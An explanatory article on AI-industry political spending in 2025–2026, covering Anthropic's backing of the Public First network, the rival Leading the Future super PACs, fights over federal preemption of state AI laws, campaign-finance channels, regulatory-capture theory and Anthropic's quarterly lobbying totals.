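# Anthropic's political spending and the rival AI super PACs of 2025–2026

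## The two camps and the legal ways to spend money on American politics

In 2025 and 2026, American AI companies, their investors and their executives spent heavily on federal politics, on two opposing sides. One side formed around Leading the Future, a network of linked committees and nonprofits that share leaders and money. It wants a single, light set of national rules for AI. The other side formed around Public First, a smaller network that wants stronger safeguards and whose best-known backer is the AI company Anthropic. Critics accuse Anthropic of paying for regulation that would suit the company. Its defenders answer that somebody has to offset the money on the other side. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing who these groups are, what divides them and what American law lets them spend money on.

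Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models. It argues for legal duties on frontier developers, including itself. Its closest rival is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the main donors to Leading the Future, though OpenAI itself was not on the list of supporters that the group published at its launch. The group's other main source of money is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

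Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, who runs a conservative consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, who worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. In their launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they promised to support candidates who share a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who do not. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in response some months later. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, to which Anthropic has given $40 million on condition that none of it is used to influence elections. Public First also has three election committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it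 has raised $80 million* (2026).

### Whether Congress should override the states

The two camps disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these and similar state measures share a core requirement that developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Much of the industry thinks that having fifty legislatures write their own versions is costly and confusing, while people who want safeguards see the states as the only place where any have become law.

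The first serious attempt at preemption was a clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget bill of 2025, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysts pointed out that it would have made most state AI laws unenforceable, with no federal rules to take their place. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the idea (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate struck the clause on July 1, 2025, which Hung (2026) reads as a clear rejection.

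President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws himself. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose only duty is to challenge these laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. Opponents replied that a president has no power to erase state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers the dispute step by step. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, thinks preemption will need a bipartisan compromise in Congress anyway.

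Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced the first full draft of such a compromise in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

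Carson objected that the draft turned the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a ceiling stops them from going further, so its effect depends on how high Congress sets it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it worse than no law as written, because it would override too much state law. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on developers in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reports that revisions to the bill are moving toward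 her position.

The two networks' stated positions are closer than their attacks on each other suggest. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto said that Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework". He denied that it opposes state laws, citing its support for the final version of New York's. Carson told the same reporters that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive approach. Anthropic itself says Congress should leave state rules alone unless it passes a "rigorous" law covering catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (Rozen, 2026).

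Both sides would accept a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but they disagree about how strong it would have to be. The disagreement is large because a weak law that barred states from going further would leave the country with less AI regulation than it has now. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking the states, which is a little unfair to a group that endorsed a state law. But the suspicion has some basis, since Andreessen Horowitz supported preempting state laws in 2025 with nothing to replace them.

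### The four channels

Under American law, a company or its executives can put money into a fight like this one in four main ways. The rules differ on who may pay, what the money may buy and how much must be disclosed to the public.

| Channel | Who may pay, and how much | What it may buy | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Any company or person, no limit | Staff and outside firms who press lawmakers and officials | Quarterly totals, subjects and bills, lobbyists' names |
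| Corporate PAC | Employees and shareholders, by choice, up to $5,000 a year each | Gifts to candidates, up to $5,000 per election | Donors above $200 a year, every gift to a candidate |
| Super PAC | People, companies and unions, no limit | Advertising and other campaigning for or against candidates, but no gifts to them | Donors above $200 a year, and its spending |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Anyone, no limit | Lobbying, advertising on issues, some election work | A yearly financial return, usually without donors' names |

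If a company with $1 million to spend on AI policy spends it on lobbying, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires it to file a report every quarter. The public could then learn, for example, that the company spent about $250,000 between January and March, and that its lobbyists worked on the FRONTIER Act and contacted the House and the Senate. The company does not have to name the members it met or say whether it supported or opposed the bill. Its reported total includes fees paid to outside lobbying firms, which also report those fees, so adding the company's and the firms' totals together counts the fees twice.

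Almost none of the $1 million could go through a corporate PAC, a committee tied to a company but funded by capped, voluntary gifts from its employees. Federal law has barred companies from giving to candidates since 1907, according to a Supreme Court ruling reproduced by FindLaw. The company may pay only the committee's running costs and the cost of asking employees for money. To raise $1 million for candidates in one year, the committee would need 200 employees to give the maximum. It can give each candidate $5,000 per election, and the law treats the primary and the general election as separate, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle*. That makes $10,000 per candidate, so the committee would need 100 candidates to spend the full amount. Anthropic formed such a committee, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Its filings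 with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) will list everything it gives to candidates and the names of its larger donors.

A super PAC could take the whole sum in one cheque. This is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It mainly makes independent expenditures, which is money spent to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court threw out the limit on donations to committees that did only this kind of spending, in a case called SpeechNow. Until then, an FEC spokeswoman told PBS, such a committee could take only $5,000 a year from any one person. Companies and unions may now give too, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, though companies with federal contracts may not. The court kept the disclosure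 rules because, according to the FEC's summary, it reasoned that reporting requirements put no ceiling on anyone's speech.

The super PAC's next regular report would therefore disclose the $1 million, the company's name and the date. Further reports, due within a day or two when an election is near, would show how much the super PAC spent for or against each candidate. But because the super PAC pools its money, nobody could match the company's cheque to a particular advertisement. The super PAC may also pass the money on to another super PAC, which buys the advertisement under a different name.

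The fourth route is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. The company gives its $1 million, and in the ordinary case the public learns nothing about who gave it. The nonprofit files a yearly return with the tax authorities, which for money received in 2026 would come out in 2027 at the earliest, and the $1 million would sit there inside a larger total. Meanwhile the nonprofit could run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI. As NOTUS explains, it can mostly stay out of the election filings as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". (Broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election are an exception.)

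The nonprofit could also give the $1 million to a super PAC, which would then have to report the nonprofit as the donor. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic committee in the Public First network, received nearly $10 million this way from Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The transfer is public, but outsiders can't tell from the filing whose money it was. People know about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors either.

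### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies funded for the 2024 elections. The two groups are also linked through Andreessen Horowitz, which was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Vlasto, who is also Fairshake's spokesman. As Sledge (2026) describes the method in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an industry builds a huge fund, uses it to punish candidates who favour regulation the industry dislikes, and spends on allies and potential allies in both parties. Fairshake spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto.

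Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to the value of a currency. CNBC presents the law as the result of the spending. The timing is consistent with that, but crypto had also gained a friendly president and friendly majorities in both chambers, so it is hard to tell how much Fairshake contributed.

Such a fund is effective partly because of money it never spends, since legislators who have watched a colleague lose can fear the same outcome without being threatened. Public First presents itself as protection against that fear. When it announced its fundraising in June 2026, Carson promised that no elected official who backs AI safeguards would "stand alone".

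### Why the totals disagree

Published figures for the same group can differ by a factor of two or more, usually without anyone lying. For example, CNBC puts Fairshake's spending on the 2024 elections at $200 million, while Sledge puts it in the tens of millions.

One cause is the gap between what donors have pledged and what a committee has received. Leading the Future opened with more than $100 million "already committed", meaning pledged. It later said the network had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. NOTUS compared these claims with federal filings. The main super PAC had received $50.3 million, and its two sister super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, had raised only another $750,000 from outside the network. No federal election filing accounted for the remaining amount, about $74 million.

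Some of the missing money surely went to the nonprofit side. But the three super PACs held about $50 million of the $70 million in cash, leaving $20 million for the other groups. If all $125 million had arrived, the nonprofits and any state committees would have had to spend more than $50 million in half a year. It seems more likely that much of the total was still only pledged. Another $25 million did arrive the next quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

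Reported totals depend heavily on what a reporter counts. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* gives both that $25 million, which is one committee's receipts over three months, and "more than $140 million", which is the total the whole network claims since its launch. Public First's figures are even harder to verify because most of its money goes through the nonprofit. It announced in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, which outsiders cannot check.

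Transfers between committees in the same network inflate the sums further. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million and passed $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Adding both committees' receipts would count that $3.4 million as $6.7 million. Leading the Future moved $20 million to its two sister super PACs in the same quarter. An accurate total has to subtract these transfers, but some published totals don't.

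*Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, by the watchdog group Public Citizen, credits Leading the Future with $50 million through March 2026, but the committee reported about $75 million in its filings for the same period. Public Citizen counted corporate money, so the $25 million that the Brockmans gave as individuals would explain the difference.

The most reliable figures for election spending are independent expenditures, because a committee has to report each one and name the candidate. These figures are much smaller than the sums in the announcements. By the end of June 2026, the two networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them, while CNBC found at least $44 million spent on 40 candidates for Congress. That count leaves out most of what the nonprofits spend on issue advertising, which they do not report to the FEC.

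## What the capture charge claims and what spending could prove

The best-known accusation against Anthropic came from the White House. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also urged AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

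Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published a rebuttal that stressed how much the company had worked with the administration. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sided with Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

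By the autumn of 2026, columnists on the left and the right were making similar complaints. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objected to the term "capture" because, in his view, big business created these rules and so has no need to capture them.

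These writers share a suspicion but define capture differently. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) describes it as a company taking control of the officials who enforce a law that the company cannot repeal. By that definition, Anthropic could hardly be guilty of capture in Washington, because Congress has passed no general law on frontier models for officials to enforce.

### What economists mean by capture

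The theory dates from George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, in which the Chicago economist challenged the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. As a rule, he wrote, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but scholars now associate the idea with Stigler more than with anyone else.

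Stigler argued that a politically powerful industry may want rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while a rule that keeps new firms out protects the existing ones. Oil import quotas raised the cost of petroleum products to Americans by $5 billion or more a year, and he thought refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash payment with every newcomer. An industry can also use rules against a competing industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler argued that an industry gets such rules by giving political parties "votes and resources", and he listed campaign contributions among the resources.

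He also believed that researchers could infer a law's purpose from its effects by looking at who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this method finds capture far too easily, because almost any regulation makes somebody better off.

Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, and the industry causes this by its own "intent and action". The definition covers both writing and enforcing laws, so it includes the situation Carney describes. It excludes a company that merely happens to benefit from a rule. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence or argument could refute, and then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's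 interests. They also have to show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of that change.

Motive alone isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a son's bitter argument with his father a few days before the father is murdered. The argument gives the police a reason to look at the son, but no court should convict him on that alone.

Even a document that looks damning may not prove capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He reasoned that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads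 captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. So even proof that Anthropic had shaped an AI safety law in its own favour would not show that the country should have no such law.

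Stigler mostly worried about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms weaken or block rules to save money. They name preemption as one of its tools. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions. In the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is probably now much more common than pressure to expand it.

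### Lobbying, rivals' costs, and bootleggers

Lobbying isn't capture on its own, because a company can lobby for a rule that helps everyone, or lobby for a harmful one and fail. Stigler treated persuasion and hired lobbyists as ways for people with a large stake in a decision to have more influence than their votes alone give them, since indifferent voters' ballots count just as much as theirs.

A second idea related to capture, raising rivals' costs, comes from the study of competition between firms. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed how a company can gain by making its competitors' business more expensive. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, summarise the strategy's advantages over predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs is more credible, can be profitable in the short run, and works even if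 the rivals stay in business. It also doesn't require government involvement. One of the earliest examples, from 1968, involved a company negotiating higher wages for key workers, which its competitors would then have to match.

Regulation can have the same effect. To use invented figures, if a safety rule cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. The large company might welcome the rule for that reason alone.

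But the rule might still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's theory on this point. The US requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective favours large, established firms, which can bear the expense more easily. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were supposed to make banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Neither example shows that the public lost on balance. A rule that raises rivals' costs is capture only if it also leaves the public worse off and the industry deliberately brought that about.

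Sacks's mention of fear-mongering recalls a third idea, which Yandle introduced in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* retells the story behind the name. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales of legal alcohol, which competed with their illegal moonshine, but their financial interest might never have been enough to persuade a legislature. Baptists wanted the same ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. Yandle concluded that industry wants protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while citizens believe the regulation's only goal is to serve them. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints his conclusion.

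Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were different people. Sacks casts Anthropic as both, a company that would profit from regulation and argues for it on moral grounds it doesn't believe. But Yandle's account doesn't require anyone to be insincere, and it doesn't settle whether banning Sunday liquor sales was good law. Many people with no stake in Anthropic also fear catastrophic accidents or misuse of AI. Whether or not they are right, a company's agreement doesn't make their fears less sincere.

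### The charge in four premises

As an argument, the charge against Anthropic looks like this:

1. Anthropic pays for influence over AI policy.
2. The rules it seeks would benefit it over its rivals.
3. That benefit would come at the public's expense.
4. Anthropic's effort shapes the rules that governments adopt.

Sacks calls this a "strategy," which implies that Anthropic seeks the rules because it would benefit from them. Carpenter and Moss would also require that motive, since they don't count accidental gains as capture.

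Spending records can show that Anthropic pays for influence, which nobody seriously disputes. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its main subjects. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Anthropic has also been open about why it pays. When it announced its first $20 million for Public First Action, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, The Spokesman-Review reported.

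The same records contain almost no evidence of whether the rules would favour Anthropic over its rivals. Testing this premise requires reading the rules and working out what each kind of developer would pay to comply.

Financial filings offer even less evidence about whether the public would lose. That depends on how likely AI is to cause serious harm, how much a given rule would reduce that harm, and how much the rule would slow progress or weaken competition. Much of the argument about capture is an older argument about the risk from AI. People who think the danger is small will see most safety rules as a burden that mainly helps incumbents, while people who think it is large may consider the same rules too weak, even if Anthropic profits from them.

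Spending records help a little in judging whether the effort shapes the rules. A company that spends nothing probably has less influence than one that spends millions, but the amount spent doesn't measure the influence gained. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* presents Sacks's accusation alongside a 511% increase in Anthropic's lobbying and suggests that its lobbyists deserve part of the credit for its legislative victories. The article attributes the increase to Trump's second term, yet its starting figure comes from early 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. The main victory it describes is the Senate's removal of the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's side won even though OpenAI and Google, one of the largest companies in the industry, had pushed for the ban, which would be odd if money decided the matter.

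Election spending has the same problem. Groups linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI's investors spent more than $15 million on messages for and against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). Shortly before the primary, the advertising seemed mainly to have made him better known.

Draft legislation is better evidence of influence than money, and a draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had turned its policy proposals into bill text and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. He said policymakers had wanted to see what the ideas would look like in legal form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces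 his statement and objects to both the bill's terms and the decision to circulate it.

The leak shows deliberate action and gives researchers a text to compare with whatever Congress eventually passes. If distinctive wording from the draft appeared in a law, it would support the claim of influence far better than any spending total. So far the draft, like Olney's letter, shows what an interested party wanted but not whether it got it. The early signs for Anthropic were poor. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put the company on the defensive. When Amodei renewed his appeal to Congress, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside the company.

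### Two companies, one gift

To see what a donation can reveal about motive, suppose two AI companies each give $20 million to a group campaigning for the same safety law. The leaders of the first company, the believer, think advanced AI could kill a great many people and that the law would make this less likely. The leaders of the second, the profiteer, think the danger is exaggerated but expect the law to hold back smaller competitors.

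Their gifts would look identical in any public record, and their press releases would probably match too, since the profiteer has every reason to sound like the believer. Either company could have written what Anthropic said when it announced its first $20 million, that AI companies should help the technology serve the public good, "not just their own interests" (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, 2026).

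Some invented numbers show how little the gift proves. Imagine 100 believers and 100 profiteers, and suppose that 50 of the believers and 60 of the profiteers would make such a gift. Of the 110 companies that give, 60 are profiteers, which is about 55%. An observer who thought that a company was equally likely to be either should therefore move from 50% to 55% on hearing about the gift. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

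odds of a profiteer after the gift = odds before the gift × (chance that a profiteer gives ÷ chance that a believer gives)

In this example the fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, so even odds become 1.2 to 1. Someone who was 80% sure that the company was a profiteer would go up to about 83%, and someone who was 20% sure would go up to about 23%, so they would disagree almost exactly as much as they did before the gift.

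A company interested only in profit could sensibly spend $20 million on a law that may never pass, so the risk alone doesn't show conviction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the law were worth $2 billion to the company and the gift raised its chance of passing by two percentage points. The gift would bring in $40 million on average, twice what it cost. A company that expects the law to save lives has at least as much reason to pay. Doubling the gift to $40 million might not do much to help an observer tell the two companies apart either, because large stakes can justify the larger sum for both.

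An action is more useful as evidence when one kind of company takes it much more often than the other. Suppose the law's sponsors consider an amendment that would raise the donor's own costs and exempt its smaller competitors. If 40% of believers but only 5% of profiteers would support the amendment, a company's support should lower a 50% suspicion that it is a profiteer to about 11%. If 20% of profiteers but only 1% of believers would produce an internal memo recommending the law because it would keep startups out, finding such a memo should raise the suspicion from 50% to about 95%.

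Anthropic's choices among real bills are evidence of this more useful kind, but they are hard to interpret. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. A company trying to burden its rivals might have preferred the tougher bill, while the weaker one would have suited a company that wanted to look responsible without accepting strict rules, or a sincere one that thought SB 1047 badly designed. The record is therefore slight evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants high barriers to entry, and for the theory that it wants mild rules for itself.

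Companies also have mixed motives. Anthropic's leaders may believe AI is dangerous and also notice that safety rules suit their business, and people tend to find it easy to believe what profits them. In that case, it's more useful to ask whether they would still back a safety rule that cost Anthropic more than it cost OpenAI or Google.

Knowing a company's motive wouldn't settle whether its spending was capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires the company to knowingly push policy away from the public interest. A company that spends money to pass a law for its own profit doesn't meet that definition if the law turns out to protect the public. Nor does a company that sincerely believes in a law that does more harm than good, although supporting it would be a serious mistake.

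### Leading the Future under the same definition

If these standards apply to Anthropic, they also apply to Leading the Future. Its donors pay for influence. According to CNBC, AI companies and executives in both camps are betting that their election money will let them influence the AI bills in Congress. Lighter national rules would also plausibly save money for OpenAI and the AI companies Andreessen Horowitz has invested in. Such rules would benefit a large part of the industry, whereas the charge against Anthropic concerns an advantage over rivals, but the definition of capture covers both.

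The disagreement is again about whether the public benefits. An early advertisement against Bores argued that laws like New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". If that is true, replacing those laws with a light national standard could be good for the country as well as for the donors. If it is false and the donors know it, their campaign closely fits the description of corrosive capture, including its use of preemption.

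A donor who sincerely fears that state laws will let China overtake the United States and a donor who just wants lower compliance costs could each give $25 million to the same super PAC. The donation is therefore weak evidence of either motive.

Carpenter and Moss offer Leading the Future a partial defence. They think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when it comes through elections than when a regulator carries it out alone, because voters have had a chance to approve it. Public First can use the same defence, since the safety laws it wants would also have to pass through elected legislatures. But Carpenter and Moss also say that an industry can capture a legislature, and they list campaign contributions as one of the means.

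They also suspect that firms can unite more easily behind deregulation, which lowers costs for most of them, than behind barriers to entry, which help some firms and hurt others. That might be one reason a venture capital firm and the president of a frontier developer funded the same network, though ordinary agreement about policy would explain it just as well.

To judge either network without assuming the answer, one needs an independent measure of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Policy that serves an industry at the expense of those laws would then be captured. This works well for an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration, which has a statute to follow, but frontier AI has no comparable federal statute. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, and measured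 against those, a federal override with nothing in its place looks corrosive. Yet if Congress passed the override, it would itself be a federal statute and so help define the public interest by Carpenter's measure. Sacks's charge depends on the assumption that state AI laws do more harm than good, while the matching charge against Leading the Future depends on the opposite assumption.

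## Anthropic's federal lobbying

Anthropic began lobbying in Washington in 2023. That year it had no registered lobbyists of its own and paid outside firms $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner. In 2024 it hired its first in-house lobbyist, the former Justice Department lawyer Rachel Appleton, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and began filing its own quarterly reports. Legilist, a site that collects lobbying records, lists the amounts up to March 2026. The figure for the next quarter comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

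| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $250,000 | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $360,000 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 | $840,000 | $3,130,000 |
| 2026 | $1,560,000 | $1,970,000 | – | – | $3,530,000 in six months |

Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, and the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Spending jumped in the spring of 2025, when Congress was debating the ten-year ban on state AI laws, fell by about a sixth at the end of that year, and then nearly doubled in a single quarter.

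*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter. If Anthropic's spending grew at the same rate as the group's, it came to about $2.4 million. This is a rough estimate, since one of the other two companies could account for most of the rise.

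### Anthropic beside other technology companies

Anthropic now spends more on lobbying than OpenAI but still much less than the largest technology companies. The figures below come from The Next Web and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), except Microsoft's first-quarter amount, which is calculated from its reported 13% increase.

| Company | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
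|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.4 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second of these quarters, so Anthropic has passed it too. In the first quarter of 2025, OpenAI outspent Anthropic, $560,000 to $360,000. In the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft spent $2 million, Google $3.6 million and Meta $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Anthropic spent about half as much as Microsoft that quarter, and almost three quarters as much by the spring of 2026.

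*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying, Google's parent company Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Meta spent more than eight times as much as Anthropic. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta also spent the most of the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

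These totals do not show how much each company spent on AI policy, because the larger companies lobby on many other things. In the spring of 2025, for example, Amazon's lobbying included satellite communications, music licensing, taxes and trade, and Meta's included misinformation and the radio spectrum, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). Companies do not have to report their spending by subject, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of its $26 million went to AI. Anthropic might well spend more on AI policy than some companies with larger totals.

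On the other side of the preemption fight, Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times what it paid in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That figure excludes the firm's own staff, while Anthropic's $3.13 million for the same year includes both staff and outside firms, so the two can't be compared directly.

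### What one quarterly report contains

Anthropic (2026) reported lobbying expenses of $1,560,000 for January to March 2026 in a filing dated April 20. According to a presentation by the law firm Skadden, such a figure has to include the pay and overheads of employees who lobby, the fees of outside lobbyists, and the part of any trade association dues that goes to lobbying. Under guidance from the Clerk of the House, a company that employs lobbyists has to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying.

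Anthropic used "Method A", which counts costs by the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Those definitions cover only federal lobbying, so the $1.56 million excludes anything Anthropic spent on persuading legislators in California or New York, even though state laws are at the centre of the dispute between the two camps. Other work can also escape disclosure. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for messaging advice. The fees are not made public because Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne.

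Anthropic filed its subjects under three official headings: the computer industry, science and technology, and defence. The lists under the first two headings are identical and the defence list is a shorter version of them, so a count of every mention would make the lobbying look far broader than it was. Without the repeats, there are 16 entries. Some are as vague as "Artificial Intelligence and National Security". Others name a particular measure, such as the KIDS Act, a bill on children's online safety, or the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Anthropic listed for its provisions on export controls and distillation. (Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which lets a competitor copy some of its abilities cheaply.)

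Such reports don't include positions, so this one doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the AI OVERWATCH Act passed, amended or stopped. This is a serious limitation when people add companies' lobbying together. POGO's article gives a total that includes money from Anthropic, which opposed the ban on state AI laws. Beside that total, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, complains that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO does add that companies' stances vary, but readers have to look at public statements and leaked drafts to learn how.

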